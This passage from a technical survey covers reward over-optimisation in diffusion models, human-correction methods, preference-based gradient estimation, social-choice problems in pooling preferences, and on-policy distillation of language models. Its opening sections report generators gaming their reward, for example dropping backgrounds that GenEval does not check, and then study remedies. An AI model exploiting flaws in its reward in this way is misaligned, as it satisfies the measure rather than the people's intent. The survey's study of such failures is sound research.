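Liu and colleagues saw two other signs when they used their reward model's score without its slope. After 780 training steps, people appeared in scenes whose prompts had not mentioned them, and pictures drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for realism. PickScore, which was not used in training, rose along with the reward model's score at first, then levelled off or fell.

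*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that the damage depended on the kind of reward. The generator repeated the same few styles, colours and layouts when the reward came from a model of human preferences. When the reward came from GenEval, a program that checks for the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, the generator produced the objects but simplified the background or left it out. GenEval doesn't check backgrounds, so dropping them doesn't lower the reward.

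He et al. measured the trade-off by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and checking the results with HPSv3, which they did not use in training. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
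| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The *penalty* here increases as the model moves away from the original, as measured by KL divergence. Applying it to all images preserved quality and variety but limited the GenEval score to 0.81. This fits Liang and colleagues' observation that the penalty slowed training but that, at the same score, the images had similar faults with or without it. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from stopping at a lower score.

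GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose scores look least trustworthy. The warning sign is an image that ranks much higher in its batch under the training score than it does on average under two other reward models. GARDO also periodically replaces the original model with a recent copy of the learner, so that the penalty doesn't hold back progress, and gives extra weight to images that score well and differ from the rest of their group. Without this extra weight, HPSv3 was 8.61 and diversity 19.98, so the selective penalty accounts for only part of the improvement.

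### Several rewards and different training at each step

Another remedy is to train on several scores at once, since an image that exploits flaws in one may score poorly on another. When Liang and colleagues added a human-preference reward to GenEval, the images had backgrounds again. The problem kept growing, though more slowly, and they still recommend stopping training early.

Combining scores also lowers performance on each one. Liang and colleagues' method scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on GenEval alone, and 0.924 when also trained on prompt matching and human preference. GRPO's score fell further, from 0.962 to 0.771. In He and colleagues' experiments, adding two other rewards to a lettering test made lettering improve much more slowly.

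A score for the finished image does not normally show which of the many denoising steps helped or harmed it. Liang and colleagues use a critic, made from a copy of the generator, to predict the final score from the noisy image at each step. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the human-preference score to 0.391, compared with 0.378 for GRPO. Starting the critic from the preference model instead gave only 0.350, perhaps because that model had learned from clean images.

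After training, the critic can also steer the generator directly. The software calculates the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to the noisy image and adds a little of it to each step, without changing any parameters. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a single steered image scored higher than the best of several unsteered images. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, choosing the best of several unsteered images worked better than steering. Combining the two methods gave the highest scores on both models.

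It may also help to change the objective in the course of denoising. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, reward the generator for leaving the noise behind in the early steps, for the preference score and some variety in the middle, and for staying near the original model's output at the end. They compared methods after each had raised an aesthetic score from 5.5 to about 6. Their images had a *Fréchet distance*, a measure of how far a set of images differs from a reference set, of 49.4. An older method, DDPO, had a distance of 95.2, though the closest competitor had 53.3. (They write of "backpropagating" the reward, but mean copying the final score to every step. No derivative of the reward model is involved.)

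Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, go further and train only on the middle steps. Training begins when the match between image and prompt stops fluctuating, and ends when the score stops improving much. They argue that the later steps mostly adjust details, and that training on them encourages over-optimisation. If that also holds for slopes, it is a problem for ReFL and DRaFT-K, which concentrate on the late steps.

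### Using human corrections to repair the score

All these remedies take the score's errors as given and try to limit the harm. A person who sees the learner exploit an error can also correct the action. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine such corrections with an imperfect reward. Their method, ICoPro, is for tasks with a finite list of actions, so it uses the critic's scores and no slopes. It repeats three stages:

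1. The learner acts, and the teacher looks at short recordings and may replace an action in each with a better one.
2. Training changes the critic until it usually gives the teacher's action the highest score.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues with the imperfect reward, while the loss from the second stage keeps the corrections in force.

That loss is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, teacher's action)

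where the margin is zero for the teacher's action and a fixed positive number for every other. Suppose a car's critic gives 5 to staying in lane, 4 to moving left and 3 to slowing down. The teacher says "move left", and the margin is 1. The largest value in the first term is 5 + 1 = 6, so the loss is 6 − 4 = 2. It reaches zero only when moving left scores at least 1 more than every alternative.

The third stage spreads the effect of a correction. If moving left now has a higher value in one state, actions that lead to that state also become more valuable. To save the teacher work, ICoPro also uses the choices of a recent copy of the critic as labels in states the teacher has not corrected. The reward function stays fixed throughout, and only the critic that learns from it changes.

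Jiang and colleagues limited the labels to 1% of the steps and used simulated teachers for most experiments. In the Atari game *Boxing*, the learner scored 2.0 with the reward alone, 25.0 with a version of HG-DAgger that used only corrections, and 61.5 with ICoPro. The simulated teacher scored 66.1. Replacing up to a quarter of the corrections with random actions did little harm.

The Atari results are better evidence of learning speed than of how well the method handles faulty rewards, because the simulated teachers had learned from the same reward. A highway driving task is a better test of faulty rewards, because the teacher had learned from a more carefully designed reward while the learner received cruder ones, some of which ignored speed or lane changes. Learning from the reward alone gave unstable results, but with 1,500 corrections ICoPro came close to the teacher's driving under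 each version of the reward.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a small test in which human teachers supplied 500 corrections. On the highway, the reward only penalized crashes, so it did not reward speed. The trained car still overtook others at a high average speed, which the researchers could never achieve with that reward alone. It crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a policy that cloned the same corrections without any reward.

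## Can preferences be turned into a direction?

A learner can also get a direction from comparisons without a reward model. It makes small changes to its own actions, asks a judge whether each change is an improvement, and works out a direction from the answers. This takes many comparisons, and if there are several judges, they may prefer changes in opposite directions.

### From a comparison to a step

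*Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) uses a simple version of this method. Let d be the number of controls.

1. The learner picks a random direction u, an arrow of length 1 with one entry for each control.
2. The judge compares the current action with the same action changed by δu, where δ is a small number.
3. The answer counts as +1 if the change was an improvement and −1 if it made things worse.
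4. The learner takes (d/δ) × answer × u as its estimate of the direction of improvement, and moves a short way along it.

Suppose a car has a steering wheel and a brake, and it should steer more but is already braking correctly. The learner first tries u = (0.6, 0.8), which increases both steering and braking. The judge calls this better because of the steering, so the estimate points along (0.6, 0.8). Next the learner tries (−0.8, 0.6). The judge calls this worse, so the minus sign flips the estimate to (0.8, −0.6). The two estimates sum to (1.4, 0.2) because the steering changes reinforce each other and the braking changes nearly cancel.

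The more controls there are, the more answers it takes for the sideways movement to cancel out. On average, 64% of each arrow's length lies along the right direction when there are two controls, but only 0.8% does when there are 10,000.

The factor d/δ comes from an older method for judges who can say how large the improvement was. Dividing by δ turns a difference in score into a slope, and multiplying by d makes up for the small share of the slope that a random direction captures. When the judge says only "better" or "worse", every estimate has the same length however much the action matters, so the training algorithm has to control the step size.

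### From search engines to policies

Yue and Joachims (2009) apply an early version of the idea to a search engine in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. They change the weights of the ranking formula by δu, mix the old and new formulas' results on one page, and see which ones the user clicks. The weights move a short way along u if the new formula's results get more clicks, and otherwise stay the same.

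Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent can ignore losses because a slightly changed formula wins about half the time whichever way it moves, and the steps it takes after those wins mostly cancel over random directions. This leaves a small average step, proportional to δ/d, towards a higher chance of winning. If the quality of the results has a single peak, the total regret over T queries grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so the bound on average regret per query halves when the number of queries rises 16-fold. On artificial problems with 50 weights, the algorithm did about as well as one that was given the exact probability of winning.

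A later method, from Saha and colleagues in 2021, learns from losses as well as wins. According to *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023), it compares a change of +γu with a change of −γu and always moves towards the winner.

Judges can also rank several options at once. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, estimate a direction by averaging the differences between the better and worse option in every pair that the ranking orders. In their tests on artificial functions, fully ranking 10 options led to faster progress than picking the best of 100. They also ranked images from Stable Diffusion themselves and used the estimated direction to adjust the random noise the generator starts from. In their examples, this corrected a person's fingers and added orange juice that the prompt had asked for. The generator's parameters stayed the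 same, so each new picture needs its own rankings.

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, apply the idea to policies that act over many steps. They change the policy's parameters instead of a single action:

1. The software adds a small random change to all the parameters.
2. The old and new policies each make N attempts at the task, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
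3. M people say which trajectory in each pair they prefer.
4. The software converts the share of votes into a difference in reward. Under the logistic model, if 73% prefer the new trajectory, the difference is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.
5. It averages these differences over the N pairs, multiplies by d and by the random change, and divides by the size of the change. The result is an estimate of the *policy gradient*, the direction in parameter space that raises the expected reward fastest.

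One comparison now covers all the states in a trajectory, but d is now the number of parameters. In simulations, the method did better than two standard ways of training on preferences. But one term in its guaranteed error bound grows with d² and shrinks only with √M, where M is the number of votes on each pair. Ignoring constant factors, keeping that term below 1 for a policy with 100 parameters would take more than 100 million votes on each pair.

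Step 4 also requires knowing how people's votes depend on the difference in reward. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids this requirement by using only which of two policies wins a majority vote, not the margin. The two policies can't be too similar, however, because chance differences between attempts can hide a small improvement. Showing people larger batches of attempts allows the policies to be more similar, but people find large batches hard to compare.

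### Why more steps may not remove the error

Wang and colleagues let the result of each action vary by chance, as it does when road conditions change between trips. They measure progress by the slope that remains, which is zero at an optimum. After T steps, their bound on the average remaining slope is proportional to

1/√T + σ + σ_f

apart from logarithms. Here σ measures how much the slope varies from trial to trial, and σ_f how much the result itself varies. More steps shrink only the first term.

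One difficulty is choosing δ, the size of the test change. When δ is tiny, the improvement is smaller than the chance variation, so the answer is close to random. A larger δ makes the comparison easier, but the slope may change over that distance. The noise term in the bound is proportional to σ_f/δ and the curvature term to δ, so no choice of δ removes both.

When a teacher says only that one option is better, the learner also doesn't find out by how much. If driving slightly faster saves one minute on nine trips out of ten and adds 20 minutes on the tenth, it adds 1.1 minutes per trip on average. But a teacher who compares individual trips will prefer driving faster 90% of the time. More of these comparisons would make the learner more certain that it should drive faster, which is the wrong direction.

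The bound does not prove that every method must stall. In simulations with a one-parameter controller, the error kept shrinking towards zero, though more slowly near the optimum. In *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) identify a kind of noise that does average out. They assume that the judge's chance of answering correctly rises smoothly from 50% as the difference between the options grows, as it does in the logistic model. The share of "better" answers then indicates the size of the difference, and the estimates average out to the gradient multiplied by a fixed positive number. A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the gradient's direction, so mistakes of this kind provide extra information.

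Estimating a direction from preferences takes many answers. With d controls, test changes of size δ and n answers, the random error is about d/(δ√n), and the error from curvature is roughly proportional to δ. To bring both down to ε, the learner needs δ to be about ε and n to be about d²/ε⁴. If the curvature changes smoothly, the second error is proportional to δ² instead, so the learner can use larger test changes and needs only about d²/ε³ answers. Chen and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on these rates. With one control and ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 10,000 answers in the first case and 1,000 in the second, apart from constant factors. A seven-jointed arm needs 49 times as many.

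### The price of an accurate direction

The learner needs far fewer questions if the judge makes no mistakes, especially if it can choose each question after hearing the last answer. With two controls, the possible directions form a circle. Each answer to "is this change an improvement?" rules out half of the circle, so well-chosen questions halve the remaining range each time. After 16 answers, the range is narrower than 0.0001 radians, or about 0.006 degrees. If the learner has to choose all its questions in advance, the best it can do is cut the circle into equal slices, which takes about 31,000 questions for the same accuracy.

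*Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that with d controls, about d·log(1/ε) comparisons are necessary and sufficient when each question can depend on earlier answers. The number of comparisons can't be much lower because each answer carries one bit, and the number of distinguishable directions grows exponentially with d. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) separately proves, with explicit constants, that the learner needs more than (d − 1)·log₂(1/πε) − 1 comparisons.

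Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, work out what a learner can do in a single round. They count evaluations, which are the different actions the learner has to try. The table shows the number of evaluations needed for 10,000 controls and an accuracy of 0.0001 radians. The last two rows leave out constants and logarithms.

| How the learner asks | Cost grows as | Cost in this case |
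|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | d·log(1/ε) | At least 116,000 comparisons |
| "Better" or "worse" for many changes, in one round | d/ε | 100 million evaluations |
| One ranked batch | d + √(d/ε) | 20,000 evaluations |

The ranked batch consists of opposite pairs, such as "steer more" and "steer less". If the judge only compares the two actions in each pair, the learner finds out which way each change should go but not which change matters more. A full ranking can show both. Suppose the order from best to worst is "brake more", "steer more", "steer less", "brake less". Curvature affects both members of a pair equally, so it can't have put "brake more" at the top and "brake less" at the bottom. The slope must therefore be at least as steep for braking as for steering.

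This advantage is guaranteed only if curvature has nearly the same effect in every direction. In the example with 10,000 controls, the effect can differ between directions by at most about a millionth of the slope's effect, times a constant. Without a limit on curvature, a ranking is no better in the worst case than pairwise signs. In that case, adding rounds helps far more than getting more detailed answers. Pan and colleagues' formula gives about 2 million evaluations with two rounds and 360,000 with four, down from 100 million.

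Their experiments showed a similar trade-off. On two regression problems with six and nine parameters, and with at most 16 rounds, the learner that used rankings ended with 18% and 42% of the remaining error of the learner that used only signs. With no limit on rounds, an older method that tries one random direction at a time got closer to the optimum than the ranking method, but took 244 and 340 rounds. A computer produced all the rankings from exact scores.

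### What this asks of a person

The figure of 20,000 evaluations understates the work for a person, who still has to rank the results. Sorting 20,000 items takes at least 257,000 pairwise comparisons. A ranked batch saves trials and waiting time, which matters when a robot has to carry out each action, but it doesn't reduce the number of judgments the person has to make.

The number of comparisons needed to find a direction depends mostly on the number of controls. With only a steering wheel, one correct comparison gives the direction, just as "steer more" would. For an arm with seven joints, finding the direction to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) takes at least 10 error-free comparisons. The direction is different in every state, so correcting 100 states would take at least 1,000 comparisons, or 83 minutes at five seconds each. The robot would also have to return to each state to try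 the alternatives. For an image made of 3 million numbers, the same accuracy would take at least 5 million comparisons.

A learner can often use a cruder direction, as in coactive learning, but it then needs more steps. Tang and colleagues' bound on the remaining slope is proportional to √(d/T), where d is the number of controls and T is the number of steps, so a learner with 100 times as many controls needs 100 times as many steps for the same guarantee.

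The test changes also have to be large enough for people to notice. In theory, δ should be very small, but Tang and colleagues advise keeping it large enough for people to tell the difference. A passenger may be unable to distinguish a steering angle of 1.00 from one of 1.01, and will then guess.

Asking people for scores instead of comparisons would not necessarily reduce the number of questions. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) shows that for bowl-shaped problems, exact comparisons are nearly as efficient as exact scores. So many questions are needed because the search has to explore every direction and start afresh in each state. A reward model avoids much of this by applying what it learns from one state or picture to others, but the slope it gives may be misleading.

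In principle, a person could check such a slope. Tao and colleagues describe a randomised test of whether a proposed direction is roughly right. The number of comparisons it needs does not grow with d, but with the constants in their algorithm, the test needs 3,516 comparisons to give the correct answer at least two-thirds of the time.

### When people want different directions

Three people share a car. Driving slightly faster would raise satisfaction at a rate of 1 for each of the first two and lower it at a rate of 5 for the third, who gets carsick. The majority would vote to go faster, but the average slope is −1, so driving slightly slower would raise average satisfaction. The vote and the average differ even though none of the three has made a mistake, because a vote counts only how many people want a change, while the average also includes how much it matters to them.

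Several of the methods above would follow the majority even though nobody chose that rule. Zhang and Ying's conversion from votes to rewards would turn two votes out of three into log 2, or +0.69, so the car would speed up. The conversion treats disagreement as random error around a single shared reward.

Exact "better" or "worse" answers can't reveal the average direction. Chen and colleagues compare two populations, each split in half. The slopes are 3 and −1 in the first, averaging +1, and 1 and −3 in the second, averaging −1. Both populations answer half "increase" and half "decrease", so any method must get the direction wrong at least half the time in one of them.

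Inconsistent answers can reveal how strong a preference is, because people waver more over differences that matter less to them. Suppose that each passenger follows the logistic model. After a small test change of 0.1, the first two prefer the faster drive 52.5% of the time and the third only 37.8% of the time. Overall, 47.6% of answers favour going faster, so the pooled answers favour going slower, as the average does. With a test change of 2, 58.7% of answers favour going faster, which matches the majority instead. At that size the third passenger is already almost certain to object, so the answers can't show how strong the objection is.

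The learner therefore has to test small changes, which are hard to see, and needs about 1,700 answers to distinguish 47.6% from an even split with reasonable confidence. It also has to assume, as Chen and colleagues do, that everyone is equally sensitive to small differences. Otherwise a passenger who pays close attention counts for more than a distracted one, even if both care equally.

### Majority cycles

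With three or more options, majority preferences may not fit any set of scores. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and a reward model can't represent it because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with three or more people, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of possible replies grows. The proof divides the replies into small groups, each with some fixed chance of forming a cycle, and multiplies the chances that each group has no cycle. One case of the proof relies on a chance of only 1 in 2,304 for each group of four, so it takes about 6,400 replies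 to guarantee even odds of a cycle.

A cycle among thousands of replies may not matter if nearly everyone prefers some other reply to every reply in the cycle. Cycles can't arise if the options lie on a single scale, such as speed, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

### What a reward model learns from a crowd

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, whose input doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call such missing information *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). It can also include the day of the week or the instructions a rater received.

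Given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a reward model fitted in the usual way provably ranks the options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the alternatives. For example, suppose three people rank three replies A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the model ranks B first even though three of the five people prefer A.

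| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. One argument for this result is that B is nobody's last choice. But the result depends on C being in the data. Without C, A wins 60% to 40%. A developer can therefore change which reply the model scores highest by adding comparisons with a reply that nobody ranks first.

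The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the three supporters of A claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators could influence a real model this way.

They also describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the 20% of students who need the grant information get a value of 10 from it and 0 from other content, while the remaining 80% get 0 from the grant information and 1 from other content. The average value is 2 for the grant information and 0.8 for the other content. If students always pick what is worth more to them, the other content wins 80% of comparisons and the model learns to leave out the grant.

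*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calls the result of such pooling a reward model for a "mythical user". It measures the damage by *distortion*, the best achievable average value divided by the trained policy's average value. Distortion in the grant example is 2/0.8 = 2.5.

### Ways to handle disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data from two groups of raters, one asked to prefer helpful replies and the other harmless ones. The model was not given the raters' instructions, but it still detected the conflict between the two aims. A learner can then avoid replies with a wide range of scores. Avoiding them made the model much less likely to prefer the harmful replies sought with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

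The range shows that people disagree, but not whose preference should prevail, and caution about disagreement can work against a minority. In the grant example, the standard deviation is 4 for the grant information and 0.4 for the other content. A learner that subtracts one standard deviation from the average would score the grant information −2 and the other content 0.4, so it would leave out the grant information even if its model were perfectly accurate. A range also can't recover information that is missing from the answers. The population with slopes of 3 and −1 gives the same exact answers as the one with slopes of 1 and −3, so no model can use those answers to tell the two populations apart.

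Training a separate model for each group suits a chatbot that can give different answers to different students, such as grant information only to low-income students. This approach is less useful when everyone must share one result, as the three passengers do, because someone must still decide how to combine the models. The developer also has to know who belongs to which group, and differences within a group remain hidden.

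Each group's model has less data to learn from, though the loss of accuracy may be modest. If the number of noisy comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, as in the results of Chen and colleagues, then dividing the data equally among 16 groups only doubles the error in each group's estimated direction. The error would be larger for small groups because they would get less than an equal share of the data.

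Developers can also choose a voting rule openly instead of accepting the Borda count by default. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews rules that assign probabilities to several replies when preferences form a cycle. In the three-person cycle, the learner would give each of A, B and C a third of the time. No single reply beats this mixture. For example, A ties with itself, and its win over B is as large as its loss to C.

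*Nash learning from human feedback* trains policies using a model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. The prediction serves as the payoff in a game between two policies. At the game's equilibrium, no other policy would win more than half of its comparisons against the trained one. The developer therefore doesn't have to break cycles arbitrarily when preferences are circular, as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

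The drawback is that the same question may get different answers on different occasions. The rule also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If one reply wins a majority against every other, the equilibrium is always that reply, so this method too would speed up the car and leave out the Pell Grant.

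## How does a model teacher correct a language model?

A language model can give more detailed corrections than a person, who can fix a sentence or choose the better of two drafts but can't state how much more or less likely each possible next word should be. At each step of writing, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and then picks one. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates the probabilities it would have given at each point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

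The procedure is close to DAgger. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the teacher labels states that the student reached by itself. Labelling every state takes little time because the teacher can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The two models need the same vocabulary, or their probabilities refer to different tokens.

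The teacher corrects the student's own text, again because errors compound. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to plan a car's route as text, ending with six points for the car to reach over the next three seconds. If the model writes "12" instead of "1", the route implies an absurd speed, and the later points have to continue from there.

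### A correction at every token

Let p be the student's probabilities at some point in its answer and q the teacher's. The simplest correction uses only the token y that the student actually wrote:

signal = log q(y) − log p(y)

The signal is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal as a score for the token. The update has the same form as in the score-based COACH, except that a score arrives after every token.

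A fuller correction compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary, using the KL divergence of the student from the teacher:

KL = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

Suppose the route planner has to write either "left" or "right". The student gives each word a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives "left" 0.9 and "right" 0.1. The log ratios are log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, so the KL divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.51. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

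A choice between words has no slope, but the student's probabilities can change by any amount. They come from *logits*, one number z_i per token, which the network outputs and the *softmax* function turns into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

We can therefore treat the logits as the action and calculate the action gradient:

1. If z_i rises slightly, p_i rises at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i), and every other p_j falls at a rate of p_i·p_j.
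2. If p_j rises slightly, the KL divergence changes at a rate of log(p_j/q_j) + 1.
3. Multiplying these rates and adding up over all tokens gives p_i·[log(p_i/q_i) + 1] − p_i·[KL + 1].
4. The two ones cancel, which leaves

∂KL/∂z_i = p_i × (log(p_i/q_i) − KL)

The KL divergence is the student's average log ratio, so the gradient for a token's logit depends on how that token's log ratio compares with the average. For "left" the gradient is 0.5 × (−0.59 − 0.51) = −0.55, and for "right" it is 0.5 × (1.61 − 0.51) = +0.55. A step of size 1 against the gradient raises the logit for "left" by 0.55 and lowers the logit for "right" by 0.55. The student's probabilities become (0.75, 0.25), and the KL divergence falls from 0.51 to 0.09.

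With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the gradient has 100,000 entries, and the computer calculates all of them exactly for each token of the answer. Under the earlier bound for error-free comparisons, a person would have to answer at least 167,000 questions to find the same direction to within 0.1 radians for one token.

The gradient is exact only for reducing disagreement with the teacher, though, and the teacher may be wrong. Training also treats the text so far as fixed, so it ignores how a change at one token affects what the student writes afterwards.

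### One token or the whole vocabulary

The sampled-token signal gives the same gradient on average. If the student writes "left", the signal is 0.59 and the update changes the logits by (0.29, −0.29). If it writes "right", the signal is −1.61 and the update changes them by (0.80, −0.80). Each happens half the time, so the average change is (0.55, −0.55), which favors "left".

In this example both pushes go the right way, but with a larger vocabulary a single sample can mislead. Suppose the student writes the digit "3" and the teacher gives "3" a slightly higher probability than the student did. The update raises the probability of "3" and lowers that of every other token, including "4", even if the teacher gave "4" a much higher probability than the student did. It takes many samples to correct this, whereas the full comparison raises "4" straight away.

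Afsharrad and colleagues compared the two approaches with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a student about a fifth of the size. For the full comparison they used the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a relative of KL that measures both distributions against a mixture of the two. The student trained this way came close to the teacher in accuracy and in avoiding collisions, and it beat the student trained on sampled-token signals on every measure. But half of its training texts were correct answers from the dataset, while the sampled-token method used only text the student wrote itself, so some of the advantage may have come from those answers.

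A student can learn a lot even from the sampled-token signal. Hwang and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher for 100 steps. The student's average score rose from 46.8 to 62.2 on seven maths tests, from 24.9 to 40.2 on three coding tests and from 40.4 to 47.8 on three science tests.

### When the student is confidently wrong

The factor p_i shrinks the gradient when the student gives the right token very little probability. Suppose the student gives "left" a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher gives it 0.9. The gradient for "left" is then about −0.001, nearly 500 times smaller than when the student was undecided, so the student learns almost nothing despite being badly wrong. With the sampled-token signal, the teacher can reward "left" only when the student happens to sample it, about once in 10,000 tries. Hwang and colleagues cite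 earlier studies that found too little useful supervision when the two models' distributions barely overlap.

Swapping the student and teacher in the KL divergence changes the gradient to p_i − q_i, which is −0.9 for "left". But the student must then give some probability to everything the teacher might write. A small model may be unable to do this well and can end up writing false statements. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a compromise between the two versions of the KL divergence.

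### Text the teacher would never have written

DAgger assumes that the teacher can choose the right action in any state the learner reaches. A language model acting as the teacher may not be able to, because it learned from text that people or other models wrote, and a weak student can produce text unlike any of it. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*. At several points in training, they had the teacher complete two unfinished answers to the same question, one begun by the student and one by the teacher. Another model then scored the reasoning. By the end of training, the teacher's completion of the student's answer was clearly worse than its completion of its own answer on about 24% of questions.

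The student also learned to repeat itself. Its average score on eight maths tests rose from 5.4% to 28.5%, but its answers averaged 16,300 tokens, just below the limit of about 16,400. When asked how many down quarks a tritium nucleus contains, it gave the correct answer, 5, and then restated it until it ran out of space. This is probably because, after ten repetitions, the teacher also assigns a high probability to an eleventh, so its feedback does little to discourage repetition. The student then repeats itself more in the next round, which adds more repetition to the training text.

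Chen and colleagues break this cycle by changing who writes the training text. They sample each token from a mixture of the two models:

mixture ∝ p^(1−η) · q^η

With η = 0.2, the value that worked best, the student's probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the teacher's (0.9, 0.1) combine to give (0.61, 0.39). The resulting text stays close to what the student would write but less often reaches contexts where the teacher's predictions are unreliable. Running both models at every token would be slow, so a third model learns to imitate the mixture. The student's maths score rose to 35.4%, and its answers became 41% shorter, while training took about 13% longer. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the score rose by only 1.5 points.

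Hwang and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained the student on text from a model weaker than itself, leaving the teacher's signals unchanged. This also did better than plain distillation. The teacher's signals on the weaker model's tokens are usually negative, so the student learns to avoid them. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained entirely on text from a 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3 in maths, compared with 48.3 when trained on its own text.

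These results are evidence against the idea that on-policy text is always best. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues started with models that had only been pretrained, while Hwang and colleagues started with finished assistants. But both changes weaken the cycle in which a student's bad habits fill its own training data, and that may matter more than the quality of the replacement text.

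### Many tokens, one lesson

A student receives 7,000 corrections on a 7,000-token answer, but most of them teach it little that is new. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) recorded 64 attempts at one maths problem and trained a student on only the first part of each. Extending that part beyond 1,024 tokens barely improved the student's accuracy on other problems.

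To test whether the later tokens were just harder to learn from, Yao and colleagues divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained a separate student on each. Every student's disagreement with the teacher fell by about 92% on its own block. It also fell by 46.5% to 70.4% on the three blocks that the student had not trained on, so the students learned mostly the same thing from each block.

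We can therefore shorten most of the training answers. Yao and colleagues set a random length limit for each batch, usually a short one, so that the student still trains on the later parts of some answers. In maths, accuracy was slightly higher than with full answers, and each update used about 45% of the compute. In coding, results were similar with about 60% of the compute. The experiment with blocks used a single problem and a student with 1.5 billion parameters, so the amount of overlap could be quite different for other problems and students.

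### Choosing the moment in a long task

When an agent works through a task over many turns, such as finding and heating an object in a simulated house, the teacher may differ greatly from the agent on a choice of words that has no effect on the task, and only slightly on a decision that ruins it.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Is Not Enough*, tested whether the teacher's advice changes what the student does next. They returned the student to a chosen turn and let it continue for three turns, once by itself and once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher. The hint brought no improvement in 37% of 286 cases. A hint helped most at the turn with the strongest disagreement in only a third of attempts. They counted a hint as an improvement if the teacher assigned the continuation a higher probability, so a hint that helped with the task without raising that probability would have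 counted as useless.

The LENS-OPD method uses disagreement between teacher and student only to pick a turn to test. If a hint helps at that turn, the student is trained to produce the improved response without the hint. Within the turn, training gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's predictions differ. Early in training, the student works through only the first few turns of a task, and this limit rises as its predictions move closer to the teacher's.

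In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, a 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded 47.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% after ordinary distillation. Its 32-billion-parameter teacher succeeded 49.3% of the time. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, the student completed more tasks, 16.9% instead of 14.3%, but its average score, which gives credit for partial progress, fell from 42.1 to 35.8.

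### Edits as corrections

People can't supply probabilities, but they often correct a text by editing it. If an assistant drafts "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon" and the user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", the edit is an absolute correction. The state is the text before "Tuesday", and the label is "Thursday". Training usually minimises −log p(Thursday). The gradient of this loss is p_i − 1 for the label's logit and p_i for every other logit.

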